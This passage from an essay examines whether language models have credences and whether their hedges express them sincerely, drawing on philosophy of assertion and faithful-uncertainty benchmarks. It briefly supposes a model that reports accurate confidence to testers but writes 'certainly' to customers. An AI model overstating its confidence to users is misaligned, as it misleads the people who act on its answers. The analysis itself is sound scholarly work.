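Different runs might also have different credences. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case several times, then asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers to a given case depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them. So a model that has reasoned its way to a credence of 0.8 in one conversation may honestly report 80% there and honestly report 55% in another. Different credences are less plausible when the runs differ only in the wording of the question.

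If neither explanation is right, there are three other possibilities:

- The model has a definite spread of confidence. Its state is the whole range, as Levi thinks a careful person's can be.
- The model has some confidence, but there is no fact about which number is right. Several numbers describe it equally well, and where they stop doing so is vague.
- The model has no such state, and the figures show only how its output varies with the wording.

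These possibilities lead to somewhat different behaviour. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if the series started on Station A. A speaker with a credence of exactly 0.7 would buy it for 69 cents and sell it for 71. A speaker with a definite spread might refuse to do either, and might still refuse if the prices improved by a few cents. Smolin and Wilder's bets couldn't reveal this difference, because every bet was on the event happening. They did find that two hidden numbers gave no detectable improvement in prediction over one, which is weak evidence against a spread.

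It is harder to tell a vague credence from none at all. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, by Herrmann and Levinstein, proposes conditions that an internal state must meet to count as belief-like. According to the summary in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026), these include accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use, and a single verbal report isn't enough. If the model's answers stay between 0.55 and 0.80 however it is asked, and its choices fit that range, a vague credence is a reasonable description. If it assigns a probability above 0.5 to both "It was Station A" and "It wasn't Station A", no coherent credence fits its answers. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes measures of whether a model's confidence behaviour is consistent with any coherent credence function.

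*Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) treats a model as a mixture of views, each with its own probability. This description need not favour the definite spread, because a mixture with weights can produce a single number. If the views give Station A 0.55, 0.70 and 0.80, with weights of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, the average is 0.685. If that average guides what the model does, its credence is precise for practical purposes. The members of Levi's committee have no weights, so their probabilities don't determine an average.

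### A range, a rough figure or a safe word

Suppose the model does have some confidence that it was A, but no definite value within the range 0.55 to 0.80. "I think it's more likely than not that it was A" is true for every value in that range. "I am 70% confident" is true for 0.70 and false for 0.60, so it is neither clearly true nor clearly false. "I am 90% confident" is false for every value in the range.

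The model could report the range, "between 55% and 80%". For a speaker with a definite spread, this is the fullest honest answer. If the credence is vague, the range is too exact at both ends. The evidence doesn't show that the lower end is 55% rather than 54%, and another rewording of the question might have moved it. "Somewhere from just over half to about four in five" would be better. Ranges are also hard to train for. With single probabilities, developers can use scoring rules under which a speaker expects to do best by reporting their actual credence. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports a proof that no numerical score has this property for ranges, so a model trained with such a score might learn to report a range other than its own.

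An AI could instead give a rough figure, such as "roughly 70%". People find this easy to use, and a vague phrase suits a vague credence, although "roughly 70%" hardly covers a value as low as 55%. If the speaker's credence is a definite range, the phrase is misleading because it suggests a true figure near 70%. The philosopher Mark Kaplan makes a similar complaint about people who name 0.8 only because someone insisted on a number, which he calls false precision. The rough figure would be more honest if one value in the range had a special standing, as in a model proposed by Aidan Lyon that adds a best guess to the range.

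The model could instead use only words that hold across the whole range, such as "more likely than not". This phrase is true whether the model has a definite spread, a vague credence, or a single unknown credence within the range, so the model can use it without determining which it has. But the phrase is not very informative, since it would be equally true at 0.51 or 0.99. If the range ran from 0.45 to 0.70, the phrase would no longer hold throughout, and the model would need an even less informative one.

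An editor might print the name of a station only if it is at least 60% likely to be right, and have only the model's confidence to go on. If the model reports "roughly 70%", she will print the name. If it reports "between 55% and 80%", she will correctly conclude that its confidence doesn't settle the matter. If it reports "more likely than not", she can't tell whether it does. For a casual question, "more likely than not" is probably the best default, since it is honest in the most cases. But when a user is going to act on the answer, or asks how sure the model is, leaving out the range withholds information the user needs.

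### If there is nothing to report

If the model has no credence, all three policies fail as descriptions of its confidence, and so does "I don't have a precise credence, but I lean towards A". Keeling and Street note that if models lack credences, researchers' statements about those credences are systematically false, no matter how good the measurements are. A model's statements about its own confidence would be systematically false too.

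Murray Shanahan wrote that a "bare-bones" language model "does not really know anything", because at bottom it only predicts sequences. But in *Still “Talking About Large Language Models”* (2024) he explains that he wasn't defending a reductionist view, and that his concern is with how people use and misuse words. On this approach, the practical danger is that users will treat "I am 70% confident" as they would if it came from a friend, who has usually thought about the question before giving a figure.

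A model without credences can still say true things about its behaviour, its record or the world. "When people ask me this in different ways, I name Station A between 55 and 80 times in 100" is true whether or not the model has any confidence in that answer, though the model would need to see the test results to have grounds for saying it. If the 55% record is the best evidence available, "It's more likely than not that it was A" is also defensible as a claim about what the evidence supports. Adding "I think" would turn it into a claim about a state the model doesn't have.

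If a model has no level of confidence to report, the truth norm, calibration and a demand for good grounds that doesn't require belief all still apply. Developers could still require the model's wording to match how consistently it answers. But this would be a rule about consistency, and breaking it wouldn't be insincere, because the model would have no confidence to exaggerate and no doubt to conceal. A company that knowingly trained such a model to talk about its confidence could still deceive people.

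Anthropic's requirement that Claude convey exactly as much confidence as it has would then give no guidance on how to word an answer. The accompanying requirement that Claude's uncertainty fit the evidence could still guide the wording, if one read it as a rule about Claude's words.

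## How well confidence words match the state behind them

If a model has a definite credence of 0.7 that the series started on Station A, it seems sincere if it says "Probably A" but not if it says "Certainly A." To explain the difference, we need to know which credences each word allows. Philosophers have mostly worked on the simpler question of how high a credence must be before someone counts as believing something outright.

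### Lotteries, prefaces and the Lockean thesis

The Lockean thesis, which Richard Foley named after John Locke, is a precise form of the threshold view of belief. On this view, a person believes p if and only if their credence in p is at least t, where t is a number between a half and 1. A flat "It was A" is then sincere when the speaker's credence reaches t.

Lotteries are a problem for the Lockean view that believing something means having a credence of at least t in it. If t is 0.99 and a lottery has 1,000 tickets and exactly one winner, the credence before the draw that any given ticket will lose is 0.999, so a Lockean believes of every ticket that it will lose. She also believes that one of them will win. These 1,001 beliefs can't all be true, and she can see that. Raising t to 0.9999 doesn't help, because the same problem arises in a lottery with 100,000 tickets. Setting t at 1 removes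 the problem, but then she believes hardly anything.

The preface paradox, which David Makinson published in 1965, raises the same problem as the lottery paradox. An author makes 300 claims in a book and has a credence of 0.99 in each. If the claims are independent, the chance that all of them are true is 0.99^300, or about 0.049, so the chance of at least one mistake is about 0.951. If the threshold for belief, t, is 0.95, she believes every claim in the book and also believes that the book contains a mistake.

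Henry Kyburg answered that believing several things separately doesn't commit anyone to believing them all together. This is fairly plausible for the author, who seems quite sensible, but less satisfactory for her readers. A chatbot might write a short biography in 20 unhedged sentences, with a credence of 0.97 in each. Every sentence passes a threshold of 0.95, but if the claims are independent, the chance that the whole biography is right is 54%, and the reader can't tell that from the wording.

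### A band of credence for each word

We can extend the thesis to hedges by giving each word a range of credences. "Probably" might cover 0.6 to 0.85, and "almost certainly" 0.95 and above. A speaker uses a word sincerely if their credence falls within its range. A claim without a hedge also has a range, from t to 1.

The lower end of a confidence word's band is stricter than the upper end. Someone who says "probably" at a credence of 0.3 has said something they don't believe. At 0.99 they do believe it, but they have understated their confidence, because listeners expect a speaker to use the stronger word if they can. A speaker can sensibly say "It was probably A, in fact almost certainly", but not "It was probably A, in fact probably not." So the lower end looks like part of what the word requires, while the upper end looks more like a suggestion that the speaker can cancel.

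The range of credences that "probably" fits is vague at both ends, and a rule that accepted the word at 0.60 but rejected it at 0.59 would treat two nearly identical speakers very differently. A more sensible approach is to measure how far the speaker's credence is from what the word conveys, which is roughly what researchers do when they test language models.

It is less clear whether the thresholds should change with the stakes. The threshold for flat claims should probably rise with the stakes, for the same reason that a heavier penalty for confident errors made "Probably A" the better answer under OpenAI's first Model Spec. Words like "probably" are different, because speakers use them to convey how likely something is. If "probably safe" meant 0.7 for a ladder and 0.97 for a drug, a patient would have to work out which scale her doctor was using. It is better for the doctor to keep the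 meaning of "probably" fixed and let the patient decide whether that is safe enough.

### Overstating without lying

The usual definition of lying requires speakers to believe that what they say is false, which leaves out those who merely doubt it. In *Lying and certainty*, Marsili proposes that speakers are insincere if they think their claim is more likely to be false than true. He also considers statements that express a degree of certainty, where a word like "certainly" raises how confident the speaker must be to be sincere and "perhaps" lowers it.

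By Marsili's test, a model that says "It was A" at a credence of 0.7 isn't lying. At 0.3 it would be insincere, even if every other station were less likely, whereas the weak account of belief would count the answer as sincere because it is the model's best guess. Marsili's test seems right for lying, but it allows a speaker to sound certain at any credence above a half without lying. Most of what people complain about in chatbots' confident mistakes probably falls in that range.

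### What listeners hear

How much a confidence word overstates depends on how listeners interpret it. In a 1989 experiment by Moore, Bryant and Furrow, two puppets disagreed about where an object was hidden. From about the age of four, children tended to follow the puppet that said it "knew" over the one that said it "thought".

An unhedged sentence doesn't always sound certain, at least when its content is cautious. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, had a language model rate how assertive sentences sound, from 0 to 1, and gave it examples with scores based on human judgments. "The answer is 100" scores 1, a sentence with "probably" scores 0.689, and one that calls the odds "about even" scores 0.506. But a sentence stating without a hedge that there was no convincing evidence for a way of preventing allergies scores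 only 0.504.

Listeners also differ in the probability they attach to the same phrase. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, therefore represent a phrase by a spread of probabilities across readers, with an average and a measure of how closely the readers agree. They used three language models as stand-ins for readers and collected up to 180 scores for each phrase. The models' scores correlated with people's at about 0.85 on a benchmark of human ratings.

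The spread matters for sincerity. If half the audience takes a phrase to mean 0.5 and the other half takes it to mean 0.9, its average is 0.7, but a speaker with a credence of 0.7 who uses it gives everyone the wrong impression. A phrase that everyone takes to mean 0.7 would be much better. (Yeh and colleagues call their own measure "faithfulness", but it compares the reader's impression with whether the answer was right, so it is a world-relative standard.)

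### Scoring faithful uncertainty

Yona and colleagues score faithful uncertainty, answer by answer, by comparing two quantities. One is conf(A), the model's intrinsic confidence in A, which depends on how rarely its repeated answers contradict A. The other is the decisiveness dec(A), the probability that a reader would give to A from the wording alone. The faithfulness of a response is then

1 − average of |dec(A) − conf(A)|,

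where the average runs over all the claims in the response. In the television example, 30 of 100 runs contradict Station A, so conf(A) is 0.70. A flat "It was A", with a decisiveness of 1, scores 0.70. "Probably A", at 0.69, scores 0.99.

In practice another language model does the reading. Gani and colleagues instructed it to rate how assertive a sentence is, which isn't quite the same as how likely the sentence makes the claim seem. Under those instructions, "not enough information" counts as fully decisive. The model's ratings matched human ratings well for short hedged answers (correlation 0.88) but less well for longer passages (0.63).

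A model whose intrinsic confidence is nearly always high could get a high average score by never hedging. The standard summary score, cMFG (conditional mean faithful generation), therefore groups answers by intrinsic confidence and gives each level equal weight. A score of 1 means wording and confidence agree perfectly, and Yona and colleagues interpret 0.5 as no relation between them. They report that current leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7.

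A model scores 0.5 if it states every answer without hedging and its confidence covers the whole range from 0 to 1. If it instead called every answer "about even", it would score 0.75, and if it put "probably" in front of everything, it would score about 0.71. Its wording would not depend on its confidence in either case. So a model that scores 0.7 may be doing no better than one that hedges every answer in the same way.

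The score also doesn't show whether an answer overstates or understates the confidence behind it. "It was A" at a confidence of 0.70 and "Probably A" at 0.99 both score 0.70, although only the first is an overstatement.

Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, found a different fault. If a model's confidence never drops below 0.6, the lower levels are empty, and when the scorer fills them in at 0.5, even perfectly faithful wording scores only 0.7. Their revised score, cMFG*, covers only the range of confidence the model shows. With all three models instructed to hedge precisely, it raised GPT-5 from 0.51 to 0.61, Gemini 3 Flash from 0.59 to 0.66 and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 0.54 to 0.70. But it also raises the score for unhedged wording when the range is narrow. A model that never hedges and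 whose confidence runs from 0.6 to 1 would score 0.8, so these figures are hard to interpret without knowing what a model that ignored its confidence would have scored over the same range.

### Do models have their own code?

Models may use hedges consistently but differently from people. For example, a model might say "perhaps" whenever its confidence is about 0.9. Liu and Cohan (2026) tested for this consistency across 13 models and 11 datasets in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* For each hedge, they averaged the model's intrinsic confidence over all the sentences containing it. They then checked how well that average predicted the model's confidence when it used the hedge again.

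The prediction was off by 0.08 to 0.16 on average on new questions from the same dataset, depending on the model, and by 0.12 to 0.29 on questions from other datasets. For GPT-5 the error rose from 0.11 to 0.26, so a hedge that goes with a confidence of 0.7 in one subject could easily go with 0.45 or 0.95 in another.

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest errors, 0.08 and 0.12, but this is less impressive given that its confidence differed very little from one hedge to another, which made it easy to predict.

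Most models ranked their hedges in a similar order from one dataset to the next. Much of this consistency came from the contrast between hedging and not hedging. When Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged sentences, the rank correlation between datasets fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. These two models seem to distinguish hedged from unhedged sentences fairly reliably but to choose among hedges rather loosely. For the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the correlation stayed at about 0.78.

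Confidence words would be of limited use if a model used them consistently but with its own private meanings. A user who reads "perhaps" will take it in the ordinary sense and be misled.

### Models that think aloud

Reasoning models write out long working before they answer, which gives them many more chances to express doubt. Gani and colleagues tested seven models on mathematics, science, law and other difficult subjects, and compared the wording of each step with three estimates of confidence. The first combines the model's internal activity with the probabilities of the words it wrote. The second uses only how concentrated the model's next-word probabilities are. The third restarts the model from the same point ten times and counts how often it continues consistently with the original step.

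In the main comparison, cMFG* was mostly between 0.64 and 0.78. Training a model to reason lowered it. On graduate-level questions, the ordinary version of Llama 3.1 8B had an average decisiveness of 0.80 and a cMFG* of 0.82. The version trained on reasoning wrote more hesitations and corrections, and its decisiveness was 0.46 and its cMFG* 0.53. Yet its confidence, as estimated from internal activity, was slightly higher, at 0.89 compared with 0.84.

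This isn't obviously a failure of sincerity. Writing "wait, let me check" in the middle of a calculation may help the model do the check rather than report anything to a reader, just as people often mutter over their sums to work them out. It becomes a problem if users read the working as a sign of how sure the model is.

The three estimates also disagreed about the same reasoning. For the model QwQ-32B on a set of very hard expert questions, they averaged 0.82, 0.61 and 0.70. Across all the models, decisiveness correlated at 0.63 with the next-word estimate but only 0.10 with the restarting one. So whether a model's words match its state depends heavily on which estimate we treat as its state. Gani and colleagues suggest that there may be no single signal of uncertainty.

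### "Probably" for 70%, "better than even" for 55%

The television question is an example where the state and the record differ. In the table, the scores for "probably" and "about even" come from Gani and colleagues' examples, while the 0.58 for "better than even" is a plausible assumption. The last two columns give 1 minus the gap between the word's score and each figure.

| Reply | How sure it sounds | Match with the model's 70% | Match with its 55% record |
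|---|---|---|---|
| "It was A" | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| "Probably A" | 0.69 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| "The odds are better than even that it was A" | 0.58 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| "The odds are about even that it was A" | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.96 |

"Probably" best fits the model's confidence, but its record is 0.15 lower and closer to "better than even", so no word can fit both closely. "More likely than not" is true of both, but it is less precise. For a precise word to fit both, developers would have to change the model so that it either answers such questions less consistently or gets more of them right.

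Liu and colleagues also had to choose between the standards when they designed their training method. Their model writes a confidence figure after each sentence. During training it answers each question 32 times, a second model rates how far the answers agree, and the first model earns a reward for figures close to that level of agreement. It earns a second reward, with a twelfth of the weight, for figures that match whether the answer was right. If the model's consistency stayed at 70% and its accuracy at 55%, the combined reward would be highest for a figure of (12 × 0.70 + 0.55) ÷ 13, or about 0.69, so the trained model would still use "probably".

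The new part of the method is metacognitive feedback, in which the model also predicts how faithful its own figures are. Among answers with above-average faithfulness, training gives extra weight to those where this prediction was accurate. Afterwards, another language model rewrites each answer to replace the figures with hedges.

Liu and colleagues trained models on 2,000 questions, often about obscure facts, and tested them on ten datasets, including mathematics and science. Average cMFG* rose from 0.60 to 0.84 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.54 to 0.83 for Qwen3-8B. These gains are large, and both final scores exceed the 0.75 that a model could earn over the full range by calling everything "about even". Without the metacognitive weighting, the averages reached only 0.77 and 0.51. The rewritten answers scored 0.82 and 0.83, so little was lost in turning numbers into words. Accuracy also rose,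 from 31% to 41% for Llama and from 55% to 57% for Qwen.

### What a low score says about sincerity

A low score shows that a model's wording is a poor guide to its confidence as the tester measured it, which is a good reason not to rely on the wording. The score isn't yet evidence of insincerity, because people who say they are certain and then waver have often just misjudged themselves. A model may be even less able to judge its own confidence, because the tester computes that confidence from many repeated answers and the model has access to only one of them in any conversation. It also learned to write from text in which, as Yona and colleagues note, people rarely express doubt.

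For a model to be insincere, it would have to do more than use confidence words that don't match its internal state, such as giving an accurate figure when a tester asks how sure it is but writing "certainly" to a customer when it is no more sure.

A high score also does not prove that a model is sincere. Yona and colleagues warn that a model could learn to hedge whenever a question mentions an obscure person. It would usually be uncertain on those questions, so its hedges would match its confidence quite well without depending on it. In Liu and colleagues' method, the model supplies the confidence figure, but a different model chooses the words to express it. A score can also rise because the model's confidence changes. Gani and colleagues compared Qwen3-8B with a model built on the same base but trained on another model's reasoning. The second model sounded surer, yet its next-word confidence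 was lower, and its cMFG* on the expert questions was 0.79, compared with 0.55 for Qwen3-8B.

Interventions on a model's internal activity, like those of Marks and Tegmark, could show whether its words depend on its internal state. If testers weakened whatever inside the model favours Station A, and "It was A" changed to "Probably A", they would have some reason to think that the hedge reports the model's confidence. If the wording stayed the same while the model began giving different answers to the same question, its wording would be only a habit of style.

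## Asserting something while stating low confidence in it

A model whose unqualified answers overstate its confidence could try to correct this by adding a figure, as in "It was Station A, but I am only 40% confident." This tells the user both the answer and how unsure the model is, but it sounds absurd. Philosophers have long used similar sentences as evidence of what assertion requires.

### Moore's duck

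The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that some sentences are absurd to assert even though they could be true. Littlejohn's *Moore's Paradox and Assertion* discusses one of Moore's examples, in which a forgetful cook can't sensibly say "The duck is in the oven, but I don't believe it is." Someone else could say the same of him, and the next day he could say that the duck was in the oven but he didn't believe it. Denying knowledge instead of belief is just as absurd, as in "None of the guests will be late, but I don't know whether they will."

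Moore argued that people who assert something imply that they believe it, so the cook implies something and then denies it. Littlejohn thinks this explanation is incomplete because Moore needed a further assumption for "I bought the gin, but I believe that I didn't", and would need another for the version about knowledge. Moore also didn't explain why such things are absurd to think. The cook's sentence is no less absurd as a thought, unlike "Nobody is speaking now", which is absurd to say but sensible to think.

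Igor Douven therefore starts from rational belief. As Littlejohn presents it, his argument has three assumptions:

- anyone who rationally believes two things together rationally believes each of them;
- anyone who rationally believes something is more confident in it than in its opposite;
- anyone who rationally believes something is at least as confident that they believe it as that they don't.

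Suppose the cook rationally believed his whole sentence. Because he would rationally believe its second half, he would be more confident that he doesn't believe the duck is in the oven than that he does. But because he would also rationally believe its first half, he would be at least as confident that he does believe it as that he doesn't. These can't both be true, so nobody can rationally believe the sentence. For the knowledge form, Douven adds the premise that people who rationally believe something are at least as confident that they know it as that they don't. Littlejohn worries that this premise is ad hoc. If high probability is enough for rational belief, someone can rationally believe that a lottery ticket will lose while being sure that they don't know it.

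The second assumption rules out "It was Station A, but I am only 40% confident", since a coherent speaker would then be 60% confident that it wasn't. But it doesn't rule out "It was Station A, but I am only 70% confident", which sounds almost as bad. Lauer, in *‘I believe’ in a ranking-theoretic analysis of ‘believe’*, finds a similar tension in the word "believe". "It wasn't A, but I believe it was" sounds incoherent, as if "I believe" committed the speaker to A, yet people often say "I believe it was A" to avoid committing themselves fully. Lauer argues that resolving the tension requires a theory on which belief comes in degrees.

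### How the norms explain it

The knowledge norm rules out all three forms. Nobody can know the cook's whole sentence, because knowing the first half would normally involve believing it, which would make the second half false. Nobody can know both halves of the knowledge form either. Most philosophers would also agree that someone who is only 40% confident of something doesn't know it.

The truth norm permits each sentence whenever it is true. Whiting could add that speakers who say the guests will be late, and then say they don't know whether this is so, are admitting that they lack warrant for the first claim. That explains why we would criticise them, but not why the sentence sounds close to nonsense.

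The cook can satisfy the belief norm only if he is wrong about his own beliefs, because he must believe that the duck is in the oven and also believe that he doesn't believe it. The norm allows the knowledge form, since people believe many things they know they don't know. Whether it allows the graded form depends on how much belief requires. Suppose a model gives Station A 40% and each of ten other stations 6%. On the weak reading, the model believes it was A because A is its best guess, so it may assert both that it was A and that its confidence is low.

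Lackey's norm permits Stella's Moorean sentence about evolution, so Lackey needs her separate rule against misleading people to explain why the sentence sounds odd. On a commitment account, the speaker takes on a duty to defend the claim and immediately gives any challenger a reason to doubt it.

### Why the oddness may prove too much

The knowledge norm gives the simplest explanation of why these sentences sound bad, so its defenders rely heavily on them. Mandelkern and Dorst think the explanation fails. Their quiz contestant may say that he doesn't know when the Seven Years' War started and then guess, "The war started in 1760", but he can't say, "The war started in 1760, but I don't know whether it did." If each remark is acceptable alone, the knowledge norm can't explain why they are so bad together. Even those who find the flat guess slightly odd have to explain why the combination is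 so much worse.

The oddness also appears when speakers deny meeting a standard much stricter than knowledge. "Slippery Pete's going to win this, but I'm not absolutely certain he will" sounds wrong, and so does "Miriam lost, but I wouldn't bet my life that she lost." A norm strict enough to explain both sentences would forbid people to say where they parked unless they would bet their lives on it.

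A certainty norm might avoid this result if, as Vollet thinks, what counts as certain depends on context. Its defenders could say that merely mentioning certainty raises the standard. Mandelkern and Dorst reply that the standard doesn't rise so easily. Suppose Catherine says she is sure that John will bring Indian food and, when asked whether she is certain, answers "No, of course I'm not certain." She seems to have contradicted herself, but if the question had raised the standard, her two remarks would be consistent.

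Mandelkern and Dorst tentatively propose their own rule, which they call epistemic posturing: while asserting something, act as if you are absolutely certain of it. They compare it to giving orders. A kidnapped man can properly shout "Let me go!" without expecting anyone to obey, but it is odd to say "Close the door! I don't know if you will." The rule applies only within a single speech act, so a speaker can state something and express doubt about it in the next sentence. They admit that they can't say why there should be such a rule, and that for now it only summarises the examples.

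Their negative point seems right for the graded form. "It was Station A, but I am only 99% confident" also sounds odd, and hardly anyone would conclude that assertion always requires more than 99% confidence. So the oddness of "only 40%" doesn't show that 40% is too low for a flat assertion, although it may be too low for other reasons.

### What people make of these sentences

*Moore perspective-taking* (Van Elswyk and Rubio-Fernández, 2026) reports six experiments with 600 participants in total. People found Moorean sentences such as "It is raining, but I don't think that" more acceptable than contradictions such as "It is raining, but it isn't", but less acceptable than ordinary sentences such as "It is raining, but it's okay". The pattern was the same whether the speaker was a person or an artificial agent such as ChatGPT.

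The difference from contradictions matters because some theorists think that Moorean sentences are inconsistent. On a proposal by Gillies that Littlejohn describes, asserting "It's raining" rules out every possibility in which it isn't, while "I don't believe it" leaves some of those possibilities open. If this fully explained what is wrong with Moorean sentences, we would expect people to find them as bad as contradictions.

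Moorean sentences became more acceptable, though never as acceptable as ordinary sentences, when the first half reflected a point of view other than the speaker's. In "The train arrives at noon, but I think it won't", for example, a listener can take the first half to report the timetable. Van Elswyk and Rubio-Fernández conclude that the oddness is a by-product of mindreading, the ability to work out what other people think. A listener who hears "It is raining" presumably takes the speaker to think so, and then hears the speaker deny thinking so.

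This explanation doesn't need a norm of assertion, though a norm that speakers should believe what they say may be why listeners expect them to. The result for ChatGPT suggests that people interpret a chatbot's unhedged statement as expressing its view, much as they would a person's. It doesn't show that the chatbot has a view, and on Mallory's account people might only be pretending that it does.

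### Robin and the side gate

In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested how language models judge such sentences. They ran Claude Haiku 5.5 and 11 models with downloadable weights, each with and without step-by-step reasoning. They wrote sentences about 200 propositions, such as "The side gate is closed", attributed them to a speaker called Robin, and asked whether what Robin said made sense. Overall, the models ranked the sentences as people do, with Moorean sentences between ordinary ones and contradictions. Rewording the second half, or inserting other material before it, didn't make any family of models accept the sentences more often, so the models probably weren't just reacting to a familiar string of words.

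Zheng and colleagues then changed the scene so that students take turns reading out a worksheet sentence and commenting on it. Robin's worksheet has "The side gate is closed", and she says, "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that." The table compares how often models accepted each sentence in this scene and in one where students only make their own comments.

| What Robin says | Change with reasoning | Change without reasoning |
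|---|---|---|
| The worksheet sentence, "but I don't believe that" | +53 points | +40 points |
| The worksheet sentence, "but that's okay" | +6 points | +15 points |
| "It's my turn, but I don't believe that" | −4 points | +10 points |

The classroom alone doesn't explain the large increase, because the last sentence is also Moorean, but Robin isn't reading any of it aloud. Most of the models' answers seem to reflect the fact that reading a sentence aloud doesn't commit Robin to it.

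Zheng and colleagues next tested whether the models reach these judgments by thinking about what Robin would say. They described twelve situations and had each model rate how likely Robin was to make each of four statements: the claim, its denial, "I don't know" and the Moorean sentence. In one situation, Robin has good evidence for something but a feeling makes her believe the opposite. For example, she might have read reports that a glass skywalk is safe and still expect the glass to break. If speakers say what their evidence supports, she can say that the skywalk is safe but that she doesn't believe it, whereas if they say what they believe, she will say that it isn't safe. Most models predicted that she would say it isn't safe, which fits the belief norm. The K2 family's ratings fitted both norms equally well when its models reasoned.

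The models then had to infer Robin's situation from her statement. A model that relied on its own expectations would consider only situations in which it expected Robin to say the Moorean sentence. Most models also accepted others, including the skywalk. With reasoning on, the model families accepted between 27% and 58% of situations that their own ratings should have excluded, compared with 2% to 34% with reasoning off. In their written reasoning, models often named Moore's paradox or stated that sincere assertion implies belief, but none used Robin's evidence and beliefs to work out what she could assert. Zheng and colleagues conclude that models have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences rather than a requirement on speakers.

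This mismatch depends partly on where Zheng and colleagues drew the line between unlikely and impossible. In the situation like the skywalk, Haiku gave the denial 61% and the Moorean sentence 7%, which they counted as ruling the sentence out. But Haiku gave the sentence only 1% when Robin had no evidence either way. If someone says a sentence seven times as often in one situation as in another, hearing it is a good reason to suspect the first. The ratings also concern what Robin is likely to say, not what she may properly say, just as someone can expect most drivers to speed without thinking it's legal. Zheng and colleagues also didn't include a knowledge norm among the rules they compared.

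A more basic limit is that the models judged only Robin's statements. A model could reject Robin's statement and still give an unhedged answer of its own with a confidence score of 0.40. To test for this, researchers could ask models factual questions, record each answer with its confidence score, and count the unhedged answers that score below 0.5.

### A low score beside a flat answer

Suppose an app displays "The series started on Station A" and, in a separate field, "Confidence: 0.40". Whether the two conflict depends on whose confidence the number represents and what it is confidence in.

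The statement "It was Station A" conflicts with an attached confidence score of 0.40 if the model presents both as its current confidence in that claim. If its actual confidence is 0.40, the sentence overstates it, and if its actual confidence is near 1, the score understates it. Moving the score to another field avoids the odd grammar of "but I am only 40% confident" without making the sentence sound less sure. People may also see only one of the two. If the scores are accurate and the app gives 1,000 such answers, software that ignores anything below 0.5 will discard them all, while people who copy only the sentences will repeat about 600 errors. The developer should make the sentence weaker, for example "It may have been Station A."

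If the layout makes clear that nobody is asserting the answer, the answer and the confidence score serve different purposes. In "Best match: Station A (0.40)", the name identifies the leading candidate and the number indicates how much to rely on it. A plant-identification app presents results the same way when it lists possible species with scores.

The assertion and the statement of low confidence can also serve different purposes if they come from different sources. A newspaper can print a forecaster's flat "It will rain tomorrow" beside a note that such forecasts of hers come true 40% of the time. The forecaster makes the claim and the newspaper expresses the doubt, so neither contradicts itself. A separate program that scores a model's answers could provide the doubt in the same way, but a field labelled only "Confidence" suggests that the doubt is the model's own. The company would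 need to label the score as coming from another source and avoid endorsing the model's flat assertion.

Sometimes an answer is well supported but the confidence score shown with it needs correcting. Suppose a model finds the original schedule and answers "It was A", but the confidence field still shows how often the model named A from memory, 40 times in 100. That score accurately describes the model's memory, but a user who reads it as the chance that the answer is right will trust the answer too little. The developer should relabel the score or recalculate it with the schedule included.

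### A caveat at the end

Expressing doubt in a later sentence can cancel the confidence of an earlier one. "It was Station A. I'm not sure, though, and that's only my best guess" sounds natural, as Mandelkern and Dorst's rule predicts. The reader should then treat the answer as a guess, even though the first sentence was unhedged. This works only if the reader sees both sentences, so a caveat five paragraphs later may come too late.

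A speaker can assert something while admitting some doubt, but can't sensibly stand by the assertion while denying that they believe it. In one of Mandelkern and Dorst's examples, Susanne says that her car is around the corner, admits that she isn't absolutely certain, and stands by what she said, which sounds fine. But if Catherine says that John will bring Indian food, denies that she thinks so, and still stands by her claim, her listeners will be baffled. So in "It was Station A. I don't think it was," the second sentence either retracts the first or clashes with it.

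When a model states its confidence as a number, the effect of the caveat depends on how the remaining confidence is distributed. Suppose the model says, "It was Station A. I'm only 40% confident." If it gives ten other stations 6% each, the caveat reduces the claim to a best guess. If it gives Station B the other 60%, the caveat doesn't make the answer acceptable, because the model should have named B.

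The caveat also has to identify the doubtful claim. Suppose a model writes a paragraph of ten unqualified claims and ends with "Some of these details may be wrong." Its confidence is 0.98 in each of nine claims and 0.40 in the tenth, which is about a station. If those figures are accurate, the paragraph will contain 0.78 errors on average, and 0.6 of those will come from the claim about the station. The caveat is consistent with that claim, since an author can stand by every sentence in a book and still expect a mistake somewhere. But it doesn't withdraw the claim, and like a standing notice that AI can make mistakes, it leaves readers to guess which claim to check. The model could have identified the doubtful claim by ending with "I'm not sure about the station" instead.

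## Guesses and forced answers

A speaker who adds "that's only my best guess" has chosen to guess, but some speakers are forced to. Mandelkern and Dorst's quiz contestant doesn't know when the Seven Years' War started, but he has run out of lifelines and the host won't let him pass. His answer, "The war started in 1760", looks like an assertion, but he gives it only because he has to say something.

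### Answering because one must

A forced answer can still be an assertion rather than a guess. If a judge orders a witness to say where she was on Tuesday, her answer is an assertion, and she may go to prison if she lies. But the witness is allowed to say "I don't know". When everyone understands that a speaker has to name something, as a contestant does, the answer doesn't suggest that the speaker knows it is right.

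Turri's ranking of conjecturing, asserting and guaranteeing fits the contestant's case well. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he thinks asserting always requires knowledge. When a situation demands less, the speaker performs a different act, even if the words are the same. So "The war started in 1760" would be a conjecture from the contestant and an assertion from a historian giving a lecture. This excuses the contestant without weakening the knowledge norm. The drawback is that listeners can't tell which act they have heard unless they know what the situation demanded.

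In *Good Guesses*, Dorst and Mandelkern (2021) propose that the basic rule of conversation is to say your best guess about the question. They are open to a compromise in which this rule covers all answers to questions, while assertions in a stricter sense must also be certain. On that view, the contestant needs to meet only the first rule, which seems about right.

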